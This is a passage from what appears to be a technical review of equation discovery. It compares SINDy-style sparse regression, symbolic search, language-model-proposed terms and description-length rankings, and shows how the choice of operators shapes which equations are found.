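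A second score measures how well an equation's terms match the true ones. It is the number of true terms found divided by the sum of the true terms found, the true terms missed and the false terms added, so only an equation with exactly the right terms scores 1. The table gives each method's average at each noise level.

| Method | No noise | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 20% | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
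| AutoSINDy | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| AutoSINDy, ordinary last stage | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| SINDy, fixed library | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Weak form, fixed library | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| PySR alone | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

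With ordinary SINDy as the last stage, changing only the library raised the average from 0.23 to 0.65. With the weak form, the same change raised it from 0.10 to 0.78, but the 0.10 probably makes the fixed library look worse than it is. Basiri and Nicholson switched off column rescaling in the published weak-form code because it assumes polynomial terms. The weak form with the fixed library then failed on the harmonic oscillator even without noise, and explained only 9% of the variation in its own training data.

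PySR alone was better than the fixed library at choosing the right terms but did worse on the recovery test. Its equations are short and often missing a term. On the Van der Pol oscillator, it left out the linear term in 116 of 160 runs and never passed the recovery test. The fixed library gives long equations with many false terms, but they can still predict well when there is little noise.

The size of the search also affects AutoSINDy's results. In a smaller check, Basiri and Nicholson let PySR build formulas of up to 12 or 16 symbols instead of 8. Without noise, the score for terms rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.90 respectively. With 5% noise, it fell from 0.81 to 0.70 at both lengths, because the longer formulas brought in wrong terms.

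### Passing the test with the wrong terms

The recovery test measures prediction, and an equation can pass it without having the true form. The clearest case is a system that Basiri and Nicholson call the modulated oscillator, in which the damping depends on the angle:

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -b\,\omega\cos\theta - k\theta.$$

For small swings $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, so $\omega\cos\theta$ and $\omega$ are almost proportional, and the filter keeps the simpler one. In 118 of the 160 runs on this system the final equation had $\omega$ in place of $\omega\cos\theta$, and 117 of those runs still counted as recoveries. AutoSINDy's recovery rate here is 98.1%, but its score for terms is 0.51, slightly below PySR's 0.57. If those 117 runs did not count, the overall recovery rate would drop from 89.7% to 77.5%. Other runs counted as recoveries may contain wrong terms too. Basiri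 and Nicholson report the substitution and note that data with larger swings is needed to tell the terms apart.

An equation with no sine can also score well on a pendulum. In a side experiment, SINDy with a cubic polynomial library scored an $R^2$ of 0.999 on the damped pendulum's new trajectory. But when the pendulum started 0.1 radians short of upright, the predicted angle kept growing, as it did for the cubic pendulum worked out earlier. AutoSINDy with the ordinary last stage found $-5.01\sin\theta - 0.252\,\omega$, where the true constants are 5 and 0.25, and reproduced the large swing.

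The sixth system raises a more serious doubt. It is the Lorenz system with an extra term, $\gamma y\sin(x+z)$, in the equation for $\dot z$. This is the only true term in the benchmark that the fixed library lacks, so it is the best test of whether a library built from the data can supply a term missing from a large fixed one.

Judging by the published figures, AutoSINDy seems to have usually missed the sine term. Under the study's counting rule, the system's other seven terms take 13 operations with all their coefficients written out, and the sine term brings the total to 18. AutoSINDy's median equation has 13 operations. Without noise, AutoSINDy's $R^2$ on the new trajectory is 0.994, the same as that of a polynomial library, which cannot express the sine term.

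The eight-symbol limit is a likely reason. The full equation for $\dot z$ takes 14 symbols even when factored. PySR could produce $y\sin(x+z)$ alone, which takes six, but a formula that short fits better if it uses $xy$ and $z$ instead.

### Whether the method needs prior knowledge

Basiri and Nicholson write that AutoSINDy identifies the correct terms "without prior domain knowledge", but they chose PySR's operators: +, −, ×, sine, cosine, square and cube, with no sine or cosine allowed inside another. The next table shows the operations the six true equations need besides adding variables and multiplying them by constants.

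| System | Terms | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator | none | none |
| Damped pendulum | $\sin\theta$ | sine |
| Modulated oscillator | $\omega\cos\theta$ | ×, cosine |
| Van der Pol | $x^2\dot x$ | square, × |
| Duffing | $x^3$ | cube |
| Extended Lorenz | $xy$, $xz$, $y\sin(x+z)$ | ×, +, sine |

The operator set can express every term in the true equations, and each of its four functions appears in at least one of them. The study therefore cannot show how AutoSINDy behaves when the law contains something outside the set, or how many false terms it picks up when the set includes functions that no system uses.

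The enzyme law is an example of the first case. PySR had no division, so it could not generate $x/(0.3+x)$, and AutoSINDy would have to return an approximation made of powers and sines. The procedure would not detect the missing term, because the filter only removes duplicates and the last stage only removes weak terms. Laws with a square root, an absolute value or an exponential would cause the same problem.

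Adding division, exponentials and absolute values to the set would close some of these gaps, but the drawbacks are unknown. Kowaliw and Doursat found that extra functions did no harm in genetic programming when they judged results by error. In AutoSINDy, longer formulas lowered the score for terms when there was noise, and more operators might do the same.

The method still requires less prior knowledge from its user than an ordinary library does. Someone who lists sine and multiplication does not need to know that the sine acts on $\theta$ and not on $\omega$, or that a cosine multiplies the damping. The user makes assumptions about the operators instead of the terms. These assumptions are weaker, but they still determine what the program can find.

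The benchmark is also easy because the true sines and cosines contain no constants to fit, unlike the law of a pendulum measured in degrees. PySR can fit such a constant, but only to noisy rates of change, and the last stage cannot correct it because it adjusts only the weight in front of each term. If both $\sin x$ and $\sin(1.02x)$ were on the list, the filter would also choose $\sin x$, since the two are nearly identical over most ranges and $\sin x$ is simpler. In these six systems, the version without a constant is always the correct one.

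### Tuning functions inside a chosen family

Other methods fit the constants inside the functions. The user picks a family, such as $\sin(\nu x + \psi)$, and an optimizer chooses $\nu$ and $\psi$. ADAM-SINDy (Basiri and Nicholson) learns frequencies and exponents this way. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism*, also optimize these constants but judge each choice by long-term prediction. For each trial setting, their program runs the sparse regression, then simulates the resulting equation from the first measurement to the end of the recording, feeding each prediction into the next. The optimizer looks for the setting with the smallest total error.

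In their first example, a robot arm, they rescaled and shifted the angle so that the law contains $\sin(0.1x_1 - 0.2094)$. The equations found with a fixed library of 22 terms, including $\sin x_1$ and $\sin 2x_1$, predicted the motion poorly. Adding three sines with randomly chosen frequencies and shifts did not help. When the optimizer chose the frequency and shift, it found 0.1000 and −0.2094, and the regression returned the true equations. At the highest of five noise levels, one equation gained a false sine term.

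All three libraries predicted a single time step about equally well, and their accuracy differed clearly only in the long simulation. A step lasts a hundredth of a second, so the arm barely moves and even a wrong equation produces little error. Long-term prediction is therefore a better test of a library than the one-step error that ordinary SINDy minimizes.

The optimizer recovered the law because the family contained it. No choice of $\nu$ and $\psi$ turns $\sin(\nu x + \psi)$ into $x|x|$. Yonezawa and colleagues acknowledge that the user must still specify the family, which will take some trial and error, but they consider this easier than choosing exact functions.

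O'Brien (2024), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics in the Presence of Library and System Uncertainty*, instead learns the missing functions. He removes part of the library and replaces it using sparse coding, which looks for a small set of patterns that can be combined, a few at a time, to represent each sample of the data. Sparse coding ordinarily produces patterns of numbers, not formulas, so a scientist would still have to work out which function each pattern represents.

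A similar trade-off appears in the second example of Yonezawa and colleagues, the air system of a diesel engine. Its physics is too complicated for them to choose a family of functions from it, so they added five adjustable bell-shaped functions, with 60 constants in total, to a library of 28 polynomial terms. With random constants, the predictions diverged. With optimized constants, the error in the intake pressure over the longer recording fell to 1.1%, from 4.2% without the bell-shaped functions. The optimizer tuned the constants on that same recording, so these figures do not show how well the model would predict new data.

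Enough bumps can approximate any smooth curve, so they are useful for prediction but uninformative about mechanism. One of the optimized bumps is centered where recirculated exhaust makes up 1,356% of the intake gas, which is impossible. An engineer could use the model to control the engine but could not infer a physical law from that term.

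## Language models as a source of missing terms

An optimizer that tunes the frequency inside a sine cannot add a function that the user never listed. AutoSINDy finds its candidate terms by symbolic search, but only over operators that a person chose. A language model might suggest a term that the designer left out, because its training text includes much of what scientists have written about pendulums, enzymes and friction. If an analyst describes the variables as the angle and speed of a pendulum, the model will very likely suggest a sine.

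### LaSR, LLM-SR and SR-Scientist

Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, added a language model to PySR and called the result LaSR. LaSR mostly uses PySR's usual evolutionary search, but the language model does the mutation or crossover in about one step in a hundred. After each round, the language model also writes short remarks on what the best formulas have in common, for example that they contain sines, and later prompts include these remarks. The "concept library" holds these remarks, not terms to fit. LaSR found 72 of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. PySR found 59, and only three more when run for up to ten hours per equation.

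LaSR uses a language model to guide its search for equations, but the model cannot add an operator to the set that people chose beforehand. Every prompt lists the allowed operators and instructs the model to use only these. In the Feynman runs, these were the four arithmetic operations, powers, exponential, logarithm, square root, sine and cosine. Grayeli and colleagues left out the arcsine and arctangent because few of the equations need them and the search runs faster without them.

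Grayeli and colleagues also tested LaSR on 41 invented equations, where it reached an $R^2$ of 0.913 and PySR reached 0.070. They had picked those 41 from a larger set because PySR did poorly on them, so the comparison is weak evidence about PySR.

*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) drops the operator list. A language model writes each candidate equation as a short Python function with placeholders for the constants. An ordinary optimizer fits the constants, and the next prompt includes some of the best functions so far. A Python function can call any mathematical function and can contain conditions, so in principle it could describe the hard stops of the circuit-board machine.

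LLM-SR was tested on an oscillator with unusual terms such as $x\cos x$. Outside the range of the training data, its normalized squared error was 0.0005 or less, while PySR's was 0.31. This advantage did not depend on a language model, though, since uDSR, which doesn't use one, reached 0.0007. On a second oscillator, LLM-SR's error was 0.00004 with the language model GPT-3.5 but 0.029 with Mixtral, while uDSR's was 0.0015. The GPT-3.5 version did considerably worse on the second oscillator when its prompt didn't include the problem description.

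Shojaee and colleagues warn that LLM-SR depends on the quality and breadth of the model's training data, which may have gaps in some fields. The terms the method can propose are therefore still limited, but nobody can list them to check whether a given term is included.

*SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gave the language model more freedom. The model works as an agent that writes its own code to examine the data, proposes equations, and sends them to a tool that fits the constants and reports the error. It has up to 40 rounds of up to 25 turns each, and each new round starts from the best equations so far. Some of the models mostly used their code to study the residuals, the differences between an equation's predictions and the data. Discrepancy modeling also studies residuals, but the analyst still has to supply a library to fit them with.

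### Tasks that a model cannot answer from memory

A language model may score well on the Feynman equations because it has seen them in textbooks. LLM-SR's error on these equations fell to a low level in fewer than 20 rounds, which its developers took as a sign that the model was recalling them.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains 239 new problems. Of these, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable, so that, for example, a formula for energy becomes a formula for mass. Rearranging the equations may not prevent recall. Xia and colleagues decided against using these problems after their method reached a small error on nearly half of them in its first round.

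The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, contain invented terms. (The current version has 129.) They cover chemical reactions, population growth, oscillators and materials under strain. For each field, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first listed terms that commonly appear in such equations and then wrote new ones. For a reaction with concentration $A$, the usual terms include $-kA$ and $-kA^2$, and the new ones include

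$$\frac{kA^2}{1+\beta A^4} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sin\sqrt{A}.$$

The researchers combined terms of both kinds into equations, discarded those a numerical solver could not handle, and had GPT-4o judge whether the rest were novel. Two experts then checked the equations and plots of their data for plausibility.

These steps seem to prevent recall of whole equations. When three language models were given only the description and no data, they found no correct equation in chemistry, biology or materials science. In physics, the best of them got 4.5% right.

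Xia and colleagues tested several methods on the 129 tasks. At the 1% criterion, a formula passes if its error is below 1% of the true value on about 95% of the test points. SR-Scientist passed on 63.6% of tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but on only 35.7% when the agent could not analyze the data. LLM-SR passed on up to 41.1% and PySR on 29.5%. The highest symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks on which a method found the true form, was 7.75%, from SR-Scientist with a different language model.

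A new equation can consist entirely of familiar parts. The first invented term above uses only multiplication, addition, division and powers, and the second uses only a sine and a square root. A program with a standard operator set can build both without information about chemistry. High scores on LSR-Synth might therefore come from ordinary search, with the language model's scientific knowledge adding little.

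### The library-reachability study

In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility. They call a target library-reachable if a search can recover it with a given vocabulary and budget, using no information about what the variables mean. They changed only the list of candidate terms and kept the data, fitting procedure and stopping rules the same.

The fixed library comes from LaSR's published operator list. A program expands it mechanically for each variable $v$ into

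$$v,\; v^2,\; v^3,\; \sin(av),\; \cos(av),\; e^{av},\; e^{-av},\; \log(|v|+a),\; \sqrt{|v|},\; |v|^a$$

and adds some products of two variables. This gives 10 terms for a task with one variable, 30 for two and 60 for three. The search fits the constant $a$ in each term separately, which ordinary SINDy cannot do.

For the second list, a language model proposes 14 terms. Its prompt includes the variables' names, the field, the ranges of the data and some features computed from the data, such as whether a curve levels off. A program then adds up to 20 products of these terms. The third list is the union of the first two.

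Every search starts with the plain variables. In each round, it tries adding each candidate in turn, refitting all the constants each time, and keeps the candidate that lowers the error most. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if the best candidate lowers the error by less than 0.1% or the fit is almost perfect.

Yao and colleagues ran all 129 tasks with four random seeds, for 516 runs per list. They repeated the experiment with a prompt that hid the variables' names and the field, and with a weakened library that held only powers and products. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. The strict test requires a normalized squared error below $10^{-8}$ both on test points from the training range and on points outside it.

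| Candidate terms | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Strict test | True form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7 | 62.6 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
| Model's terms | 49.8 | 30.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Model's terms, names hidden | 41.1 | 22.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Fixed library + model's terms | 77.3 | 62.8 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
| Fixed library + model's terms, names hidden | 77.7 | 63.8 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
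| Polynomials + model's terms | 58.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| Polynomials + model's terms, names hidden | 49.8 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 |

The fixed library scored higher than SR-Scientist on both the 1% criterion and symbolic accuracy, without any information about the science. Yao and colleagues caution that the searches and budgets differ, so the result does not show that their method is better in general. The tasks may also suit it, because LSR-Synth equations combine separate terms and this search builds formulas one term at a time. LaSR, the source of the operators, scored at most 16.0% in the tests by Xia and colleagues, but there it was limited to 1,000 equations per task. The same operators can give very different results depending on how a search uses them.

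Adding the language model's terms to the full library made almost no difference. At the 1% criterion, the model's terms alone solved 257 of the 516 runs, and the fixed library had solved 254 of those. In a smaller check with four other language models, one run each, adding their terms to the library gained at most two tasks and lost up to five. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may propose better terms. But the library already solves 77.7% of the tasks at the 1% criterion, so even perfect proposals could add only about 22 percentage points.

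With the polynomial library, which had a large coverage gap, the model's terms raised the score from 27.5% to 58.1%. The model's terms succeeded in 144 runs where the polynomials alone had failed, and the combined search also succeeded in 141 of those runs.

### What the variable names contributed

Hiding the variable names and the field lowered the score of the model's terms from 49.8% to 41.1% at the 1% criterion and symbolic accuracy from 8.1% to 2.7%, so this information helped the model propose useful terms. Grayeli and colleagues also found that LaSR did substantially worse without variable names. They suggest that a variable called $\theta$, for instance, prompts the model to try trigonometric functions.

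But most of the gain over the polynomial library remained when the names were hidden. The model's terms raised the score by 22 points without the names and by 31 points with them. The 22-point gain came from ordinary functions such as exponentials and sines, which an analyst could have found in any list of standard operators.

The prompt may have encouraged this by specifying a diverse set of "the standard operator families used in symbolic regression" and listing polynomial, rational, exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and power terms. All of these except the rational terms appear in the fixed library in some form. A model given these instructions is unlikely to propose anything a designer of operator sets would not have considered, so the experiment provides little evidence of what it might suggest with a more open prompt.

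### Accurate formulas with the wrong form

With the full library, 77.7% of the formulas met the 1% criterion, but only 19.8% had the true form. The invented term $\sin\sqrt{A}$ shows how a formula can meet the criterion without having the true form. The fixed library has no sine of a square root because it does not put one function inside another. But it does have $\sqrt{A}$ and the free power $|A|^a$, which can become $A^{1.5}$, and these are the first two powers in the series for $\sin\sqrt{A}$.

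Write $u$ for $\sqrt{A}$, and the problem becomes fitting $\sin u$ with $u$ and $u^3$, which is the pendulum calculation again. If $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares gives

$$\sin\sqrt{A} \approx 0.998\sqrt{A} - 0.158A^{1.5}.$$

This is within 0.2% of the true value throughout the range, so it passes the 1% criterion. It fails the strict test because its normalized squared error is about $10^{-6}$, a hundred times too large. Adding more terms from the library would reduce the error, and the formula might then pass the strict test without containing a sine.

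The strict test includes points outside the training range, yet the fixed library passed it about twice as often as it found the true form. For the reactions, populations and oscillators, those points are the last tenth of the recording. If a system has nearly settled by then, its state may hardly differ from states in the training data, and a formula with the wrong form can still predict it.

The figure for the true form also depends on the scoring method. Yao and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare each formula with the true one ten times and counted a match only if all ten answers were yes. Across all eight conditions in the table, 445 formulas passed and 813 received mixed verdicts, which counted as failures, so a less strict rule would give higher scores. However, the judge could set the weights of extra terms to zero, so a formula containing false terms could still count as correct.

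The language model sometimes supplied a term that the fixed library lacked. In 26 of the 516 runs, a search using only the model's terms found the true form and a search using only the library did not, but the combined search missed the true form in all 26. Had it kept every correct form that either list produced, symbolic accuracy would have been about 24.8%, compared with 19.8% for the library alone. The combined search probably missed these forms because it keeps whichever term lowers the error most at each step, and with more candidates to choose from, a good approximation can displace the true term.

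### Removing the function that a task needs

The polynomial library lacks many functions at once. To test the effect of one missing function family, Yao and colleagues chose 15 tasks whose equations each need exactly one of four families: exponentials, trigonometric functions, logarithms or fractional powers. They removed that family from the fixed library and searched again. As a control, they removed an equal number of terms that the equation does not need.

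Without the needed family, the 1% score was 53.3%, down from 63.3% with the full library. This was 10 points lower than in the control, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 21.7. Because the interval includes zero and the sample is only 15 tasks, Yao and colleagues treat the result as an indication of the effect, not confirmation.

The result was clearer on the strict test, where the score fell from 20% with the full library to 1.7%, or one success in 60 runs. This was 20 points below the control, with an interval from 6.7 to 36.7. For the four tasks that need an exponential, removing it did not change the 1% score relative to the control, but it lowered the strict score by 25 points. As with the pendulum, substitutes can fit the data without matching the law.

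The test shows how much missing functions hurt equation discovery, but it did not include proposals from a language model. The evidence that a model can supply them comes from the polynomial experiment, where the gap was easy to fill because the missing functions were the most common ones in science.

### Whether the tasks can show discovery beyond common operators

Yao and colleagues claim that a high total score on LSR-Synth is not enough to show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge. They limit their conclusions to this set of tasks and to the libraries and budgets they tried. They do not claim that language models are useless for symbolic regression or that LSR-Synth fails at its original purpose of preventing recall.

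Tasks that the fixed library fails to solve may still be solvable with common operators. Yao and colleagues took 30 tasks that an earlier run of the library had left unsolved and gave them to a genetic programming search with a larger budget, generic operators and no language model. Five runs solved between 16 and 21 of them. For most of these tasks, the operators were sufficient, and the obstacle was how the first search combined its terms.

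The way LSR-Synth was made helps explain this. A language model wrote the new terms, and the researchers kept only equations that a standard solver could handle and that experts found plausible. The published examples of invented chemical terms use only arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, square roots, sines and cosines, all of which are in LaSR's operator set. LSR-Synth can therefore test whether a method finds a new combination of familiar functions, but is poorly suited to testing whether it can go beyond them.

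Yao and colleagues suggest running fixed libraries on a benchmark's new tasks before its release and labeling the tasks they solve. A separate group of tasks would use operator families or mechanisms that the designers keep secret from the methods being tested. Researchers would then report results on the same tasks for the fixed library, the language model's proposed terms, and the two combined. This would separate proposals that repeat the library from those that extend it, although the designers would still have thought of any secret family themselves.

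According to the review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), equation discovery by language models is far from solved and needs tests on novel systems. The LLM-SR study took a small step in this direction by including real measurements of how an aluminum alloy stretches at different temperatures, for which no established formula exists. Outside the training range, LLM-SR's error was 0.05 with one language model and 0.09 with another, compared with 0.13 for PySR. Because they had no true formula to compare against, the researchers could score the equations only by their error.

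## How the operator set decides which equation counts as simplest

When two formulas fit the data about equally well, equation-discovery programs usually prefer the shorter one. But the length of a formula depends on the operators available to write it. The hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, takes two symbols if the operator set contains tanh. If the set has only exponentials and arithmetic, the usual definition takes 13:

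$$\tanh x = \frac{e^x - 1/e^x}{e^x + 1/e^x}.$$

Both sets can express the curve, but a program that penalizes longer formulas will often select a different formula with the second set than with the first.

### Listing every short formula

The effect is hard to isolate in genetic programming, because a run may miss a formula by chance. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) avoids this problem by checking every formula up to a given size. The program lists all tree shapes with a given number of symbols and fills each one with operators, variables and constants in every allowed way. It then merges formulas that describe the same function, such as $\theta + x$ and $x + \theta$, and fits the constants, restarting the fit from up to 30 random points.

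The program built formulas from one variable, free constants, and the operators addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, inverse and power. These make 5.2 million formulas of up to ten symbols, of which 134,234 are distinct. The program is certain to find the best formula of each size if it fits the constants perfectly. On noise-free data from a bell curve, PySR and three other programs matched it for short formulas, but their errors for longer ones were often many orders of magnitude larger.

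This certainty is possible only for short formulas, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Listing the ten-symbol formulas and removing duplicates took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores.

Some operators in the set are redundant. For example, the inverse of $x$ can also be written as $x$ to the power −1. Bartlett and colleagues included such operators because they shorten formulas. This changes which formulas fit within the ten-symbol limit and how those formulas rank, even though every formula could be written without the redundant operators.

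### The description length

To rank the formulas, the researchers used the minimum description length principle. Imagine sending someone the data by first sending a formula and then sending the amounts by which the data deviate from it. A long formula makes the first part expensive, and a bad fit makes the second part expensive. The best formula is the one with the smallest total,

$$L = -\log \mathcal{L} + k\log n + \sum_j \log c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\log|\theta_i| + \tfrac{1}{2}\log I_{ii} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 3\right).$$

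The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The terms are as follows.

- $-\log\mathcal{L}$ is the misfit. $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability of the data according to the formula with its best constants.
- $k\log n$ is the cost of the formula's structure. The formula has $k$ symbols, and $n$ of them are different. Naming one of $n$ possibilities takes $\log n$ nats. All fitted constants together count as one kind of symbol.
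- $\sum\log c_j$ is the cost of whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 3 in $e^{3x}$.
- The last sum is the cost of the $p$ fitted constants. $I_{ii}$ is the Fisher information that the data carry about the constant $\theta_i$.

The last sum comes from choosing how coarsely to round each constant. Sending a constant in steps of size $\Delta$ takes $\log(|\theta|/\Delta)$ nats, plus $\log 2$ for the sign. Coarser steps take fewer nats to send but worsen the fit by $I\Delta^2/24$ on average. The total is smallest at $\Delta = \sqrt{12/I}$, and substituting this step size into the nats needed to send the constant gives the expression in the sum. A constant that needs many digits therefore takes more nats to send than one that needs few.

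Bartlett and colleagues applied the score to 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Let $y$ be the square of the expansion rate and $x$ the factor by which the universe has grown since the time in question. The formula from the standard model of cosmology, $y = \theta_0 + \theta_1x^3$, ranked 39th. Its first term represents dark energy and its second represents matter.

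| Formula | Misfit | Structure | Constants | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0x^2$ | 8.36 | $5\log 3 = 5.49$ | 2.53 | 16.39 | 1 |
| $\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$ | 7.28 | $9\log 4 = 12.48$ | 3.76 | 23.51 | 39 |
| $\theta_0+\theta_1x^{\theta_2}$ | 7.27 | $7\log 5 = 11.27$ | 6.52 | 25.06 | 84 |

The standard formula fits better than the winner by about 1 nat but takes 7 more nats to write. The researchers do not claim that the winner is the true law. Its exponent of 2 is probably a compromise between the exponents of 3 for matter and 0 for dark energy.

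The program needs nine symbols to write $\theta_0 + \theta_1x^3$ because the operator set has no cube, so $x^3$ becomes $x \cdot x \cdot x$. If the analyst added a cube operator, the formula would take six symbols of five kinds, and its structure term would fall from 12.48 nats to $6\log 5 = 9.66$. The structure term for the version with a free exponent would still be 11.27, so the standard formula would become the shorter of the two. Its total would fall to 20.69, just above the fifth-ranked formula's 20.60. If no other formula gained from the new operator, the standard model of cosmology would move from 39th place to about sixth, with the same data and the same fit.

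Bartlett and colleagues tried a milder change, writing the formula as if the number 3 were available as an exponent, and the formula rose one place in the ranking. On a second dataset, of 1,590 supernovae, it rose from 37th to 34th.

### Potentials for cosmic inflation

The data influence the ranking even less when there are only three numbers to fit. Inflation is a proposed burst of accelerating expansion in the very early universe. In its simplest versions, a single field, $\phi$, drives the expansion, and a function $V(\phi)$, called the potential, gives the field's energy at each value of $\phi$. Theorists have proposed many potentials, and observations rule out relatively few.

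In *Optimal inflationary potentials*, Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) used exhaustive symbolic regression to search for inflationary potentials. For each candidate, the program finds where inflation ends and works back 60 "e-foldings" (each a growth in size by a factor of about 2.718). It then calculates the strength of the early density ripples, known to about 10%; the spectral index, which describes how that strength varies with scale and is measured at 0.9649 ± 0.0042; and the strength of gravitational waves relative to the ripples, which observations put below 0.028.

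The search used two operator sets. Set A had the four arithmetic operations, inverse, exponential, logarithm, sine, square root, square and cube. Set B had the four arithmetic operations, inverse, exponential, logarithm and a general power. Including the field and the constants, Set A had 13 kinds of symbol and Set B had 10. The search could handle formulas of up to eight symbols with Set A and nine with Set B.

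Both sets gave the same winner, a tower of exponentials with no fitted constants:

$$V = e^{-e^{e^{e^{\phi}}}}.$$

No one had proposed a potential like it. The runner-up was also the same, but lower down the rankings differed. Set A's top ten included $\theta_0 - e^{2\phi}$, which bears some resemblance to published potentials, while nested functions dominated Set B's. The next table gives some scores for Set B. (Totals can be negative because the misfit contains a constant that depends on the units. Only the differences matter.)

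| Potential | Misfit | Structure | Constants | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-e^{e^{e^{\phi}}}}$ | −12.65 | 6.59 | 0 | −6.06 | 1 |
| $\theta_0e^{-e^{\phi}}$ | −12.79 | 6.93 | 0.69 | −5.16 | 2 |
| $\lvert\theta_0\rvert^{e^{e^{e^{\phi}}}}$ | −12.65 | 8.32 | 1.39 | −2.94 | 8 |
| $\theta_0(1-e^{-\sqrt{2/3}\,\phi})^2$ | −12.63 | 17.51 | 0.69 | 5.57 | 1,272 |

The last row shows the Starobinsky potential, one of the best-known models of inflation. Its misfit is within 0.02 nats of the top-ranked equation's, so its longer description accounts for the entire gap of more than 1,200 places.

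Which formula wins depends on one operator, the inverse. The winner's six symbols are an inverse, four exponentials and $\phi$. These are only three kinds of symbol, so the structure adds $6\log 3 = 6.59$ to its score. Without the inverse, Set B can still express the same curve by using its general power to raise the constant $1/e$ to a tower of exponentials, but that formula is in eighth place, at −2.94. The runner-up uses division instead of the inverse, so it would keep its score of −5.16 and become the winner. Both sets contained the inverse, so their agreement on first place did not test this dependence.

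The ranking also depends on how operators are counted. The $n$ in the score is the number of different symbols in the formula, not in the operator set, so a tower of identical exponentials adds little to the score. As Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge, the receiver would first need to know which symbols to expect, and the score does not count that information. If every symbol in Set B added $\log 10$ instead, the winner would total 1.17 and the runner-up −0.59, again reversing their order. Under that rule, even an operator that no good formula uses would affect the ranking, because it would increase the amount added by every symbol and so favor shorter formulas.

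Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a set of operators introduces "a prior dependence that must be taken into account". A prior is a preference among hypotheses held before seeing the data. They suggest trying several sets and comparing the results. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reviews this work along with the studies of cosmic expansion and of gravity in galaxies. He reports that in all three the method found many functions superior to the standard ones, meaning that they had a better trade-off of accuracy against length, with length measured in the chosen operators.

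### Preferences learned from known equations

Basing the preference on equations that scientists already use can make it less arbitrary. Guimerà and colleagues did this in 2020 by giving each operator a probability based on how often it occurs in a collection of published equations. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, point out a weakness of counting operators separately. The formulas $\sin(\sin(x_0+x_1))$ and $\sin x_0 + \sin x_1$ contain the same symbols in the same numbers, so they get the same probability, although a physicist would expect to see the second far more often.

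An alternative score replaces $k\log n$ with the negative logarithm of the formula's probability under a small language model. The model uses a collection of formulas to estimate the probability of each operator from the operators above it in the expression tree, so a sine inside another sine becomes unlikely if the collection has few examples of it. If a sequence of operators never occurs in the collection, the model falls back on a shorter one.

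For inflation, Sousa and colleagues trained such a model on a published catalogue of potentials. The tower of exponentials dropped out of the top ten for both sets. The new winners were

$$\theta_0\left(\theta_1 + (\log\phi)^2\right) \quad\text{with Set A and}\quad \theta_0\,\phi^{\theta_1/\phi} \quad\text{with Set B.}$$

The Starobinsky potential rose from 1,272nd to 12th in Set B. It was too long for the Set A search, but its score would have put it between fourth and fifth there.

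The first winner resembles potentials that theorists derived from supersymmetry in the early 1980s, though that form was not in the training collection. But with the best-fitting constants, it falls to minus infinity as $\phi$ grows, so it would need a correction to be physically viable. The second winner is unlike anything in the collection.

The Starobinsky potential's rise in rank is little evidence about the early universe, because its fit did not change. A prior trained on published potentials gives a smaller penalty to formulas that resemble them, which helps the search only if the true law also resembles them and hinders it otherwise.

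The operator set has an influence even here, because the researchers could train the model only on potentials that the set can express. They excluded potentials with general powers for Set A, leaving 45, and those with trigonometric functions for Set B, leaving 58.

A program can also learn which operators to favor from the data it is fitting. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* describes a method that adjusts each operator's weight during the search, separately for each of the several trees it adds together. The user still supplies the operators. If those operators cannot express the true function, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the predictions approach the best approximation the operators allow. The theorem does not guarantee the form of the equation.

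### Translating between operator sets

A well-known theorem seems to suggest that the choice of language hardly matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, $K(s)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_A(s) - K_B(s)| \le c$$

for every object $s$. The reason is that a program in A can begin with an interpreter for B, and the length of the interpreter does not depend on $s$. This is called the invariance theorem.

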